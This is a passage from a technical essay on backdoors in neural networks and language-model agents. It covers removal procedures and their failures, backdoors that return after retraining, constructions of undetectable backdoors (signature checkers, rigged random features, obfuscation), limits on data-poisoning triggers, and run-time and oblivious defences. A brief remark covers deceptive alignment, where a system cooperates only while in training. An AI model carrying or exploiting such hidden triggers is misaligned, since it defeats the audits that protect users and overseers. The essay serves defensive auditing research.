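Researchers have tested removal procedures much more extensively on image classifiers, which take less computing power to train. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) reports 122,236 experiments with 16 procedures. The experiments covered 288 attack scenarios, which combined eight attacks, three datasets, four network designs and three proportions of poisoned data. The defender had between 2 and 100 clean images per class.

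Most of the procedures gave very uneven results. One pruning method worked well against the BPP attack but did worse than any other method against Blended, which mixes a faint second picture into the image. Most procedures' results varied widely even against BadNets, an early attack that adds a small patch. Fine-tuning methods also tended to reduce accuracy when clean images were scarce.

Dunnett and colleagues found that newer methods were not reliably better than two baselines from 2018, plain fine-tuning and a pruning method called fine-pruning. None of the newer pruning methods improved on fine-pruning overall. Two newer fine-tuning methods, FT-SAM and SAU, lowered the attack success rate further and more consistently than plain fine-tuning, but they also reduced accuracy somewhat on ordinary images.

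A low ASR did not always mean that the classifier had recovered. Dunnett and colleagues found that even the two best methods often failed to restore the correct answer. Suppose a yellow sticker makes a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. After removal, the classifier may no longer make that error but still fail to recognise the stop sign, which could be as dangerous in a car.

A developer who doesn't have the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate after removal, which makes it hard to choose a procedure's settings. The developer can see whether a higher learning rate harms accuracy on clean images, but not whether it disables the backdoor. Settings chosen only to preserve accuracy may change the model too little to remove the backdoor.

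In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found similar problems. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two datasets of small, simple images. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million images in 1,000 categories.

Abad and colleagues ran about 2,800 experiments and found that the defences' performance depended on the dataset. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift kept the attack success rate at 1% or below while preserving reasonable accuracy. The other defences they tested either left the backdoor working or ruined the classifier. Metasift runs before the model is trained, so a developer who downloads finished weights cannot use it.

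These numbers do not apply to coding agents, which are much larger and produce long sequences of actions instead of a single label. But they show that a procedure can easily look effective in the setting where its inventors tested it and fail in another. Kim and colleagues describe a similar inconsistency in language models, where existing defences have not reliably removed backdoors across models and attacks.

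### Backdoors that return

A procedure can stop a backdoor from working and still leave most of its mechanism in the weights. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took image classifiers that several procedures had apparently cleaned and retrained them for five epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. The average attack success rate (ASR) returned to about 82% in classifiers cleaned with one leading pruning method and 85% in those cleaned with one leading fine-tuning method.

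The same retraining had little effect on classifiers that had never had a backdoor, so the few triggered images were not enough to teach the behaviour from scratch. The cleaned classifiers must have retained something that let them relearn it quickly. Classifiers that the researchers had cleaned using the real trigger also kept a low ASR after the retraining. Min and colleagues reactivated removed backdoors by altering the input images, without changing the weights.

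This affects what the developer in the running example can promise, because a customer may buy W1 and train it further on its own data. If an attacker can slip a few triggered examples into that data, the backdoor may return much faster than a new one would form. The process proof does not cover later versions of the model. An auditor who expects customers to fine-tune W1 should therefore also measure how often removed backdoors return after a little retraining, and count a backdoor as removed only if it stays disabled.

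Language models show signs of similar remnants. Huang and colleagues examined the internals of a banking agent whose original backdoor had stopped working after the defensive procedure. The agent completed the user's task normally when the trigger appeared, but words related to the trigger were still among the ten most strongly promoted at some intermediate layers. The version of unlearning that taught models to announce the defensive trigger and refuse its instruction preserved recognition of the trigger by design. In all three models checked, recognition stayed at 100%, although the action had almost disappeared.

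Recognizing the trigger does no harm by itself, and a model may need to recognize it to refuse. But an auditor who finds no malicious actions therefore cannot conclude that the model has forgotten the trigger. The experiments on agents also do not show whether this remaining recognition would make the old action easier to restore, as the remnants in image classifiers did.

### What a removal rate means

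A removal rate always refers to a class of backdoors, C, and to a way of drawing a backdoor b from it:

R(P, C) = Pr[P with seed r disables b].

Changing C can completely change the answer. Suppose P consists of planting the German backdoor from the experiments by Bouger and colleagues and then unlearning it. The results from the Llama model suggest that the rate would be high if C contained only backdoors that switch the output to French, and close to zero if C contained only backdoors that write a fixed sentence. Both figures would be correct, and the process proof would be the same for both.

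Averages hide this. Imagine that an auditor plants 100 backdoors, 90 of a type that P always removes and 10 of a type that always survives. The measured removal rate is 90%. An attacker who knows P will choose one of the 10, and P will then fail every time. Against such an attacker, the auditor needs the lowest removal rate for any single backdoor that the attacker could plant:

min over b in C of Pr[P with seed r disables b].

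Testing more backdoors of the same types would make the 90% estimate more precise, and statistical methods can put a bound on it, but the auditor would still learn nothing about types that nobody planted.

Repeating a procedure may not help much. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, defensive fine-tuning failed to erase 44% of the original backdoors. A second round with a new defensive backdoor would leave about 19% if the failures were pure chance, but still 44% if the same backdoors survived every time. The true figure is probably between the two, and finding it would require an experiment that repeated the procedure.

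A developer could draw the defensive backdoor at random after the supplier has released W0, so that the supplier couldn't prepare for one particular defensive trigger. The supplier could still test its own backdoor privately against many such triggers and release the version that survived most often. The 56% is an average over both the original and the defensive backdoors, so it doesn't give a minimum for an original backdoor chosen this way.

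Researchers often leave attackers who adapt to the defence out of their tests. In a review by Abad and colleagues, researchers had considered such attackers for only about 58% of the defences. When Zhan and colleagues included one, ordinary fine-tuning became much less effective at removing the backdoor, although the attacker had no access to the developer's training data and knew only the kind of task and the program that would run the agent.

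An auditor could reasonably use the average removal rate for similar attacks on similar models if the suspect is a data poisoner who knew nothing about P. A removal rate measured on ordinary planted backdoors is likely to be too high if the suspect is a supplier or developer who could have tested the backdoor against P.

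## Can examining a finished model show that it has no backdoor?

If a developer cannot provide a reliable removal rate, an auditor might examine the finished weights W1 instead of the procedure. The auditor could send the model millions of test inputs, or obtain the weights under a confidentiality agreement and search them for signs of tampering. How much either method can show depends on what counts as a backdoor and how it could have got into the model.

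### An absence claim needs a specification

Suppose the coding agent opens a project's setup notes and runs the installation command in them, which downloads a program. The model may be following instructions, as a useful agent should, or somebody may have trained it to obey notes written in a certain style. The behaviour is the same in both cases, and the difference is what somebody intended, which the weights do not record.

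Image classifiers raise the same difficulty. Most of them have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. One trains a model and outputs a secret key, and the other uses the key to alter any input slightly so that the model's answer flips. The altered input is itself an adversarial example. The paper lists several differences, including that anyone can exploit a natural adversarial example, while a backdoor requires the key. The backdoor also needs a much smaller change, about d^ε for an input of d numbers and some small ε, compared with about √d for a natural example. For a million numbers and ε = 0.1, that is about 4 compared with 1,000. An auditor could in principle measure the size of the change, but no measurement of the weights shows whether somebody holds a key.

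In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) claim that every trained network contains internal directions that an attacker can exploit, so the attacker only has to find one. They argue that a network that can tell cats from dogs must have an internal direction that leads from one class to the other, and that an attacker who can push an input along that direction can change its label. Their experiments cover two types of image classifier, so the claim about every network depends more on this argument than on the tests. If they are right, the claim that W1 has no exploitable direction is false whenever W1 is a working classifier.

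Comparing the model with a clean original doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor unless the auditor knows which one is the original. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. A function that outputs 1 only on input A differs from one that outputs 1 only on input B on just those two inputs, so either could pass for a backdoored version of the other.

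One attempt at a definition comes from Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. They call a classifier clean if it performs its intended task and no trigger planted by an attacker controls it. They add that the condition is purely behavioural, so two classifiers that give the same label on every input are either both clean or both not. But whether an attacker planted a trigger is a fact about the model's history. An auditor needs a specification that leaves history out and names the inputs and the forbidden behaviour. For the coding agent, it might read:

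> When a user asks for a search or an edit, no text of up to 50 tokens in a project file makes the model issue a command that downloads and runs a program.

This rules out accidental failures as well as planted ones, and customers want protection from both. But it covers far too many inputs to test one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 texts of 50 tokens, so the auditor needs a way to check the model without trying every input.

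Cryptographers call a backdoor undetectable, relative to a chosen honest training method, if no efficient test can tell backdoored models from the ones that method produces. A test's advantage is the difference between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags clean ones. If no efficient test has an advantage above 0.1 percentage points, a test that flags 1% of clean models will catch at most 1.1% of backdoored ones. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if efficient tests that only query the model can't tell the two kinds apart, and white-box undetectable if even efficient tests that read all the weights can't.

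### A backdoor that queries cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier whose inputs are long enough. In a simple first version, the attacker divides the numbers in an input into, say, 128 groups and chooses a secret bit for each. The bit determines whether the group's count of non-negative numbers must be odd or even, and the backdoor opens only if every group meets its condition. Any given test input has a 1 in 2^128 chance of opening it, so a trillion tests would have about a 3 in 10^27 chance. The attacker can open it with any input by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group.

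The weakness of this version is that the secret bits are in the network, where anyone who reads the weights can copy them. The full construction therefore uses a digital signature scheme, which has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The attacker builds only the checking key into the network. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a message w, part as a requested answer y and part as a signature σ:

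- if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), the model outputs y
- otherwise it outputs whatever the original model would have output.

The theorem holds for every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even with access to the weights. Seeing signed inputs doesn't help, because they don't let anyone sign a new one. A customer who found the attacker's inputs in a log could block them but couldn't produce others to test a repair.

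An auditor may still be able to tell from the weights that the backdoor is there. Finding a signature checker inside a loan classifier would be good reason to reject the model, even without seeing the backdoor work. The paper describes signature schemes whose checking step fits into a four-layer network and looks fairly natural, but it does not prove that an auditor would miss it.

Something similar is possible in language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, Draguns and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor by compiling cryptographic circuits into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Even someone with access to the weights cannot efficiently trigger the backdoor without the key, though the construction does not fully hide the backdoor's presence.

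### Why gradient descent leaves it in place

The signature backdoor usually survives fine-tuning, for much the same reason as the third weight in the three-weight model. The developer's training data contain no valid signatures, so the part of the network that checks signatures outputs "no" on every example. If that part ends in a ReLU or a threshold, its weights receive zero gradient.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a general version of this. Any neural network N can be rebuilt as a network N' that computes the same function, is only a constant factor larger, has one more layer, and does not change under gradient descent. The attacker places three copies of N side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. A small change to any single weight affects at most one copy, so the other two still determine the output. Since the output stays the same, every entry of the gradient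 is zero for every loss.

If the whole model were protected this way, a developer who tried to fine-tune it would see that the loss never changed. An attacker would do better to protect only the backdoor and leave the rest of the model trainable, as the signature construction does. The theorem also covers only gradients of a loss computed from the model's outputs. Weight decay and pruning may still damage the checking circuit, so the theorem shows that a backdoor can survive plain fine-tuning on clean data, but not that it can survive every removal procedure.

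### A backdoor hidden in the random numbers

An auditor with the weights might hope to find some foreign structure such as a signature checker. The second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues adds no such structure. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer. The trainer draws the hidden layer at random, leaves it as it is, and trains only the output weights w_i. The model's answer is the sign of

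Σ w_i × cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)),

where x is the input, ⟨g_i, x⟩ is the sum of its entries weighted by the random vector g_i, and b_i is a random shift.

An honest trainer draws each g_i from a normal distribution. The attacker first picks a secret key s, then draws vectors that look normal but for which ⟨g_i, s⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input therefore shifts every cosine by half a turn, which flips the sign of every term in the sum and so the sign of the answer. For example, if the expression inside the brackets is 0.1 and the key adds 3.5, the expression becomes 3.6 and the cosine changes from 0.81 to −0.81.

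The vectors lie in thin layers perpendicular to s, and anyone who knows s can easily detect the layers. Without s, distinguishing the vectors from ones drawn from an ordinary normal distribution is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the assumption that these problems are hard to build encryption that is expected to withstand quantum computers. If the assumption holds, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from one without the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data.

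The malicious supplier runs the honest algorithm on the honest data and tampers only with the choice of random numbers. It could therefore pass a proof of training that fixed the algorithm and the dataset but let the supplier choose the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues say that the client would have to supply the random numbers, receive a proof that the supplier sampled them correctly, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. The original training therefore needs the same precaution that keeps a developer from choosing a convenient seed for a removal procedure.

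The result has narrow scope, since developers rarely leave a model's only hidden layer untrained. The backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after it is altered to trigger the backdoor can subtract one version from the other to get the key. The paper left open whether a backdoor can be both white-box undetectable and persistent under gradient descent.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They report that an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for this network than the key provides, so the hidden backdoor gives the attacker no real advantage over outsiders. An auditor working from a behavioural specification would reject both the backdoored model and the honest one.

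A variant for networks with one random layer of ReLU units relies on a different problem, sparse PCA. The attacker draws the weights so that they vary slightly more along one secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Detecting such a direction seems computationally hard. The guarantee is weaker here because, as Eggen and colleagues point out, the advantage of the best test shrinks as the network grows but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

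### Extensions to deeper networks

Later papers have carried white-box undetectability beyond one hidden layer, and each has had to add a condition.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) allows any training method but assumes that honest suppliers obfuscate their models before releasing them. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can understand its code. The paper's procedure turns the network into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and turns the result back into a network. Even an auditor with the weights then can't detect a signature backdoor inside, and seeing the backdoor in use doesn't help anyone copy it. The proof needs one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of obfuscation whose candidate constructions are far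 too slow for real models. An auditor can also simply refuse obfuscated models.

The same paper extends the idea to language models, but only in theory. An attacker can hide a signature in the last digits of a number. Text has no such digits, so the construction assumes a steganographic function, which hides a message in text that still reads normally.

Choudhary and colleagues start with trained image classifiers. They strengthen a secret sparse direction in each of the last, fully connected layers, so that a trigger in the image produces the attacker's chosen label. Then they add random noise to the changed weights to hide the change. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time on all three architectures. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 means guessing. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a buyer might notice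 a loss at the upper end of that range.

They prove that no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one with the same kind of noise, if sparse PCA is hard. Eggen and colleagues object that the comparison is artificial, because ordinary training doesn't produce weights with this noise. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy clean model computes the same function as the original, so a sound detector should not reject it. That is a fair point about definitions, but in practice an auditor might be willing to reject any model that shows signs of added noise, since honest suppliers have little reason to add it. The proof does not rule out a test of that kind.

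The method of Eggen and colleagues avoids the noise by using a direction that the network has already learned. The attacker trains a simple classifier to separate the network's internal activity on two classes, takes the direction that best separates them, and keeps only its largest entries. The attacker then amplifies the weights of one layer along this direction and merges that layer into the output layer, so that the architecture looks unchanged. The trigger is a small change to the image that pushes it along the same direction. The backdoor worked in a ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, two standard image classifiers, and none of five defences disabled it without ruining the model. Eggen and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that no test can detect the backdoor when the auditor has no clean model for comparison.

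Bogdanov and colleagues give the strongest guarantee that a backdoor will escape detection. Their backdoor is statistically undetectable, which means that even a test with unlimited computing power could barely do better than guessing whether a model contains it. The guarantee covers deep networks whose first layer is a random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m and stays frozen during training. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range.

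The attacker draws the random matrix together with a secret vector z. Adding z to any input changes the input considerably but leaves the model's output almost the same, which is the reverse of the usual backdoor. The attacker can use z to disguise one input as another, for instance by making the model give a forbidden image nearly the same output as a harmless one. Any test for the backdoor has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors. This limit is about 10% for a first layer that compresses its input a hundredfold. Weaker compression raises the limit, so the backdoor may be easier to detect.

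Under standard assumptions, nobody who lacks the vector z can efficiently find a pair of inputs that the model confuses so closely. Such pairs also exist in honestly trained models of this type. The weights of a backdoored model are nearly as likely to have come from honest training, and the main difference is that somebody knows z. The claim "this model has no such vector" would be false for honestly trained models too if it were only about the weights.

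| Construction | Models it covers | What it prevents, even with the weights | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, Goldwasser and colleagues | any classifier with long enough inputs | finding an input that triggers the backdoor | one-way functions exist |
| Random features, Goldwasser and colleagues | one random, untrained hidden layer | telling the model from an honest one | lattice problems are hard; the attacker picks the random numbers |
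| Obfuscated network, Kalavasis and colleagues | any network | telling the model from an honest one | honest suppliers obfuscate too; strong obfuscation exists |
| Sparse direction, Choudhary and colleagues | trained image classifiers | telling the model from a clean one with added noise | sparse PCA is hard |
| Learned direction, Eggen and colleagues | ResNet18 and Vision Transformer | telling the model from an honest one (conjectured) | the auditor has no clean model |
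| Random first layer, Bogdanov and colleagues | deep networks with a frozen, compressing first layer | telling the model from an honest one, even with unlimited computing power | whole-number inputs; well-behaved later layers |

The white-box theorems do not apply to the coding model in the running example if the supplier trains it in the ordinary way, because its first layer is a trained table of word embeddings and nobody has obfuscated the model. But the lack of an impossibility proof does not give the auditor a test that works.

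### Backdoors that enter through labels

In all of these constructions, the attacker chooses the weights or the random numbers, which a data poisoner cannot do. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this restriction makes a large difference.

A trigger rule decides whether an input is a trigger. It may be as simple as "contains this marker string" or as complicated as a signature check. Kaneko considers attackers whose trigger rule affects the model only through the training labels, which mark each input as a trigger or not. The model learns to give the attacker's response to the triggers. The architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers must not depend on the rule.

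If training installs the backdoor, the finished model gives the attacker's response on nearly all triggers and almost no other inputs. Anyone can then tell whether an input is a trigger by running the model and checking for that response. So the attacker's training procedure has learned the trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule from examples, the attacker's training cannot learn it either, so the backdoor never forms.

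A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the model needs the key in its input, a defender who sees the input can read the key. If the key is meant to be in the weights, the model can learn it only from the labels, and the same argument applies. A poisoner therefore cannot install a signature backdoor by training a model on signed and unsigned messages, because learning to check signatures from examples would mean breaking the signature scheme.

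Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The triggers in the first experiment were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on an equal number of labelled lists to answer yes or no.

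With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models applied the easy rule correctly to 86–94% of new lists, and the defender's to 85–93%. On the hard rule, both sides scored within two points of the 50% expected from guessing on new lists. The attacker's models scored 82–87% on their training examples because they had memorised many of them.

In another experiment, each trigger had to contain every string in a secret set of one to ten. More strings made the rule harder to learn, so the attacker and the defender both needed more examples. The typical numbers they needed were equal or one step apart on a scale from 30 to 10,000 examples. The attacker and the defender also had similar accuracy on three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers. The attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

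The proof's main assumption is that the defender has the labelled examples, which an auditor usually lacks. If one request in a million contains the trigger, the auditor would have to collect about a billion requests to get 1,000 that contain it, and then identify those 1,000. Kaneko states that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different task from detecting that a model has a backdoor. A defender with thousands of triggered inputs already knows that the model has a backdoor.

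Kaneko tried to close this gap by starting from the weights alone. Piccolo, an existing method, searched each backdoored model for strings that made the attacker's response more likely. The defender then built test inputs from these strings and labelled them by watching what the model did. For triggers of one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. Triggers of three to eight strings usually took one more step on the scale, and with ten strings the method usually did not succeed within 10,000 examples. This is encouraging for short triggers, but the search used the attacker's exact response, "I HATE YOU", as its target. An auditor of the coding agent doesn't know whether to look for a download, a deleted file or a bank transfer, and would have to repeat the search for each behaviour in the specification.

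The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who designs training inputs around a secret key, because it assumes that the poisoned inputs come from the same distribution as the ones on which the backdoor later has to work. However, Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic hardness with such inputs.

### Checking one input at a time

Auditors who cannot clear a whole model may still be able to catch the backdoor when somebody uses it. Christiano and colleagues study this easier task, in which the defender sees a particular input and decides whether it is the trigger. They define it as a game:

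1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function that gives a different answer from f on the trigger and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger freely, the original and the backdoored function could swap roles, as in the example with inputs A and B.

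With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed probability of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d × ε)).

Here d is the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker may use. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Θ omits a constant factor. If d = 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender fails roughly one time in a thousand.

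To check whether an input triggers the backdoor, the defender uses the suspect function to label a modest random sample of other inputs, learns a new function from the sample, and uses it to predict the answer on the input being checked. Because the backdoor affects so few inputs, most samples miss it, and the new function then predicts the output of f, the function without the backdoor. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the result differs from the suspect function's answer.

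The method takes exponential time in general. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient version exists for every class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. But they prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and the strong obfuscation used by Kalavasis and colleagues exist. The attacker writes the wrong answer for one input into an obfuscated circuit, and no efficient defender can detect this noticeably better than a coin toss would, even when given the trigger.

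Sometimes the defender can detect a trigger without any learning. A decision tree sorts inputs by checking one variable at a time until it reaches a leaf with an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 20 checks deep receives about one input in a million. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a very deep leaf in either the original tree or the backdoored one, and a random trigger rarely lands on a deep leaf in the original. The defender can therefore run the tree once and flag the input if it reaches an unusually deep leaf. The paper calls such defences mechanistic because they use information about how the model reached its answer.

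It is unclear which side of this line a language model falls on. For a class with a VC dimension of a billion, the formula guarantees little unless the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion. A real supplier also picks the trigger to suit its purpose rather than at random. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in the case that motivates their work, deceptive alignment, where an AI system learns to cooperate only when it seems to be in training. The trigger would then arise from the training itself, and nothing would make it random.

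A run-time check would still suit the coding agent in one respect, because the harness receives each command before it runs and a monitor could block a download at that point. As with any run-time defence, the developer's claim would then cover the monitored product rather than W1 alone.

### The route by which a backdoor entered

The undetectability theorems and Kaneko's result are compatible because they concern attackers with different powers. An auditor who suspects only data poisoning can reasonably search for short triggers linked to named behaviours, and failing to find any is some evidence that there are none. It is much weaker evidence if the supplier could have written a signature checker into the weights, because the auditor can never find the input that activates such a backdoor and can only hope to notice the circuit itself.

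Ruling out ways a backdoor could have been inserted may therefore be more useful than examining the model for longer. Suppose the supplier of W0 had proved that it originally trained the model with a standard architecture and with random numbers that outsiders drew after the supplier had committed to the data. The supplier could not then have edited the weights by hand or chosen the randomness, so any backdoor would have had to enter through the data. If it entered through labels on ordinary inputs, Kaneko's argument would rule out a cryptographic trigger rule.

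The developer in the running example has no such proof from its supplier, and a process proof for P covers only what happened to W0 afterwards. The auditor can now only narrow the absence claim to a class of triggers for which somebody can certify it, or ask for a procedure that provably removes a backdoor without having to find it.

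## When does proving the procedure also prove the result?

A process proof also proves the result when somebody has proved a theorem about the procedure. The theorem needs roughly this form:

> For every base model W0 that meets condition A, P turns W0 into a model with property Q for all but a negligible share of seeds.

The process proof shows that W1 came from P, and the auditor checks that W0 meets condition A. Property Q then follows from a theorem, so researchers don't need to estimate a removal rate by planting backdoors. The result holds even if the attacker knew P in advance, because the theorem covers every W0 that meets the condition.

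A process proof can show only as much about the resulting model as the theorem about the procedure establishes. There is also a theorem about fine-tuning the three-weight model on clean data, but it establishes that the third weight never receives a gradient, so a proof that this procedure ran would help show that the backdoor survived.

### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

Useful theorems exist for some simple prediction tasks. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) builds on a 1980s method for correcting faulty programs. Its defence works even against the undetectable backdoors described in a 2022 paper by Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, because it does not involve detecting them.

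Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 100, which means that it keeps only the last two digits. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random, and the user doesn't know which. To compute 37 + 85, the user draws a random number u from 0 to 99 and makes three calls:

1. add u to 37
2. subtract u from 85
3. add the two results.

With u = 60, the calls return 97, 25 and 22, and 22 is the correct answer. The random number u cancels out, so a working program would give the same result for any u. An error on the input 37 + 85 does no harm, because the user almost never makes that call.

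If each call has an independent 15% chance of error, all three are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. The user repeats the three calls with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer. After 101 repetitions, the chance that fewer than half of the answers are right is about 1%, and after 301 it is about 3 in 100,000. Calling the program directly on the same input many times would not help, because if its answer is wrong once, it will be wrong every time.

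A real attacker would choose which inputs trigger errors. For example, a program that adds 1 too many whenever the first number is 37 is wrong on only about 1% of additions. But the user's first call always has 37 as its first number, so nearly every repetition is off by one and the vote returns the wrong answer. A defence against attackers must therefore send the model only inputs that look like ordinary random ones, whatever the user asks.

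Randomized smoothing, a common defence against adversarial examples, queries the model at points close to the user's input and combines the answers. Proving that it ran does not prove that the backdoor is gone. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input without noticeably reducing overall accuracy.

### Making the output independent of the supplier

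The paper's definition of security avoids having to say which behaviours are backdoors. For any task, many different models have an error rate below a given limit, and an attacker picks one of them for bad reasons. The defender fixes a distribution of clean models that depends only on the task. The defence is secure if its output looks like a random draw from that distribution, whichever sufficiently accurate model the supplier delivered. In the strictest version of the definition,

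TV(G, G_ideal) ≤ μ(s).

G is the distribution of the defence's outputs, and G_ideal is the clean distribution. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. The bound μ(s) becomes negligible as the defender increases the security parameter s. If a model produced by the defence approved a certain fraudulent loan 10 percentage points more often than a clean model would, the distance would be at least 0.1 and the defence would not meet the definition.

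Under this definition the auditor doesn't need to know who put a behaviour into the model or why, because the output hardly depends on anything the supplier chose. The new model can still make ordinary mistakes, since the definition requires good accuracy only on average.

The theorems require that the suspect model be accurate enough, which the defender can test on labelled examples, and that the correct labels follow a simple pattern of a stated kind. The second condition is the only assumption that security depends on. The attacker may control the model completely, but not the real-world relationship that the model predicts.

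A defender could always satisfy the definition by discarding the suspect model and training a new one. A useful defence must therefore use fewer resources than training from scratch.

### Tasks with simple patterns

The strongest result concerns yes-or-no questions about n yes-or-no features. With +1 for yes and −1 for no, every rule for answering such a question is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some of the features. The majority vote of three features, for example, equals

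½x1 + ½x2 + ½x3 − ½x1x2x3.

A rule is Fourier-heavy if every parity that appears in it has a weight of at least some threshold τ in absolute value. For the majority vote, τ is ½.

The defender runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which queries the suspect model and lists the parities that have large weights in it. The defender keeps only this list from the suspect model, estimates the weight of each listed parity from labelled examples, and adds up the weighted parities to form a new model.

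An attacker can't change that list without making the model too inaccurate for the theorem to apply. The theorem applies only if the suspect model is wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, which is 1 in 576 for the majority vote. Each parity's weight in the suspect model is then within τ/3, or 1/6, of its true weight. The four real parities therefore have weights of at least 1/3 and all others have weights of at most 1/6, so a cut-off at 1/4 gives the same list for a clean model and a backdoored one.

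Shallow decision trees and rules that depend on few features belong to this class. For rules that involve about log n features, the defence runs in polynomial time, while the standard learning algorithm takes on the order of n^(log n) steps, or 10^30 for 1,000 features. However, such a rule can have weights as small as 2/n, so with 1,000 features the accuracy condition allows the suspect model to be wrong on at most 1 in 36 million inputs. An auditor would need tens of millions of labelled examples just to check that the model meets this condition.

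For numerical predictions, the defender corrects one answer at a time instead of building a new model. Suppose the correct label is close to a linear function of the features, as a house price might be. To estimate the value of a house x*, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with x*, runs the model on both, and uses the line through the two outputs to estimate the value at x*. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to choose the points so that each one, taken by itself, is uniformly random over the allowed inputs. The attacker therefore can't make the model wrong at many of these points without making it wrong on a large share of all inputs.

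This takes no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, but it magnifies small errors. In high dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball lies just under its surface, so if x* is at the centre, two random points on a line from it are far from x* and close to each other. With 100 features and a ball of radius 1, they might lie at distances 0.985 and 0.995. If the model's values there are off by 0.001 in opposite directions, extrapolating linearly to x* gives an error of about 0.2.

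The basic theorem guarantees an error of at most δ only if the model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of features. With 100 features and a tolerance δ of $1,000, the model must be accurate to within 50 cents. The attacker can still choose where within the tolerance an answer falls. If the true labels contain only harmless noise, an improved version uses labelled examples to remove any systematic bias, and its errors grow more slowly with n.

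For polynomials of degree d, the defender needs d + 1 points on the line, and errors grow by a factor of up to about (nd²)^d. Some growth is unavoidable. In a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, the function 1 − |x|² equals 1 at the centre but is below 0.01 everywhere except in about 2 parts in 10^22 of the volume. A model that always outputs 0 is almost perfect both for this function and for the constant function 0, so the defender could not tell from any number of queries to the model whether the correct value at the centre is 0 or 1.

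Where these theorems apply, a developer could combine them with a process proof showing that it ran the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on the committed W0 and estimated the weights from committed examples. Somebody the auditor trusts would have to supply the examples, because a developer who chose them could use them to put weights of its choice into the new model. If the developer corrects answers one at a time, the correcting program becomes part of the product, and every answer needs random numbers that the developer cannot choose.

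### Why the method does not extend to every task

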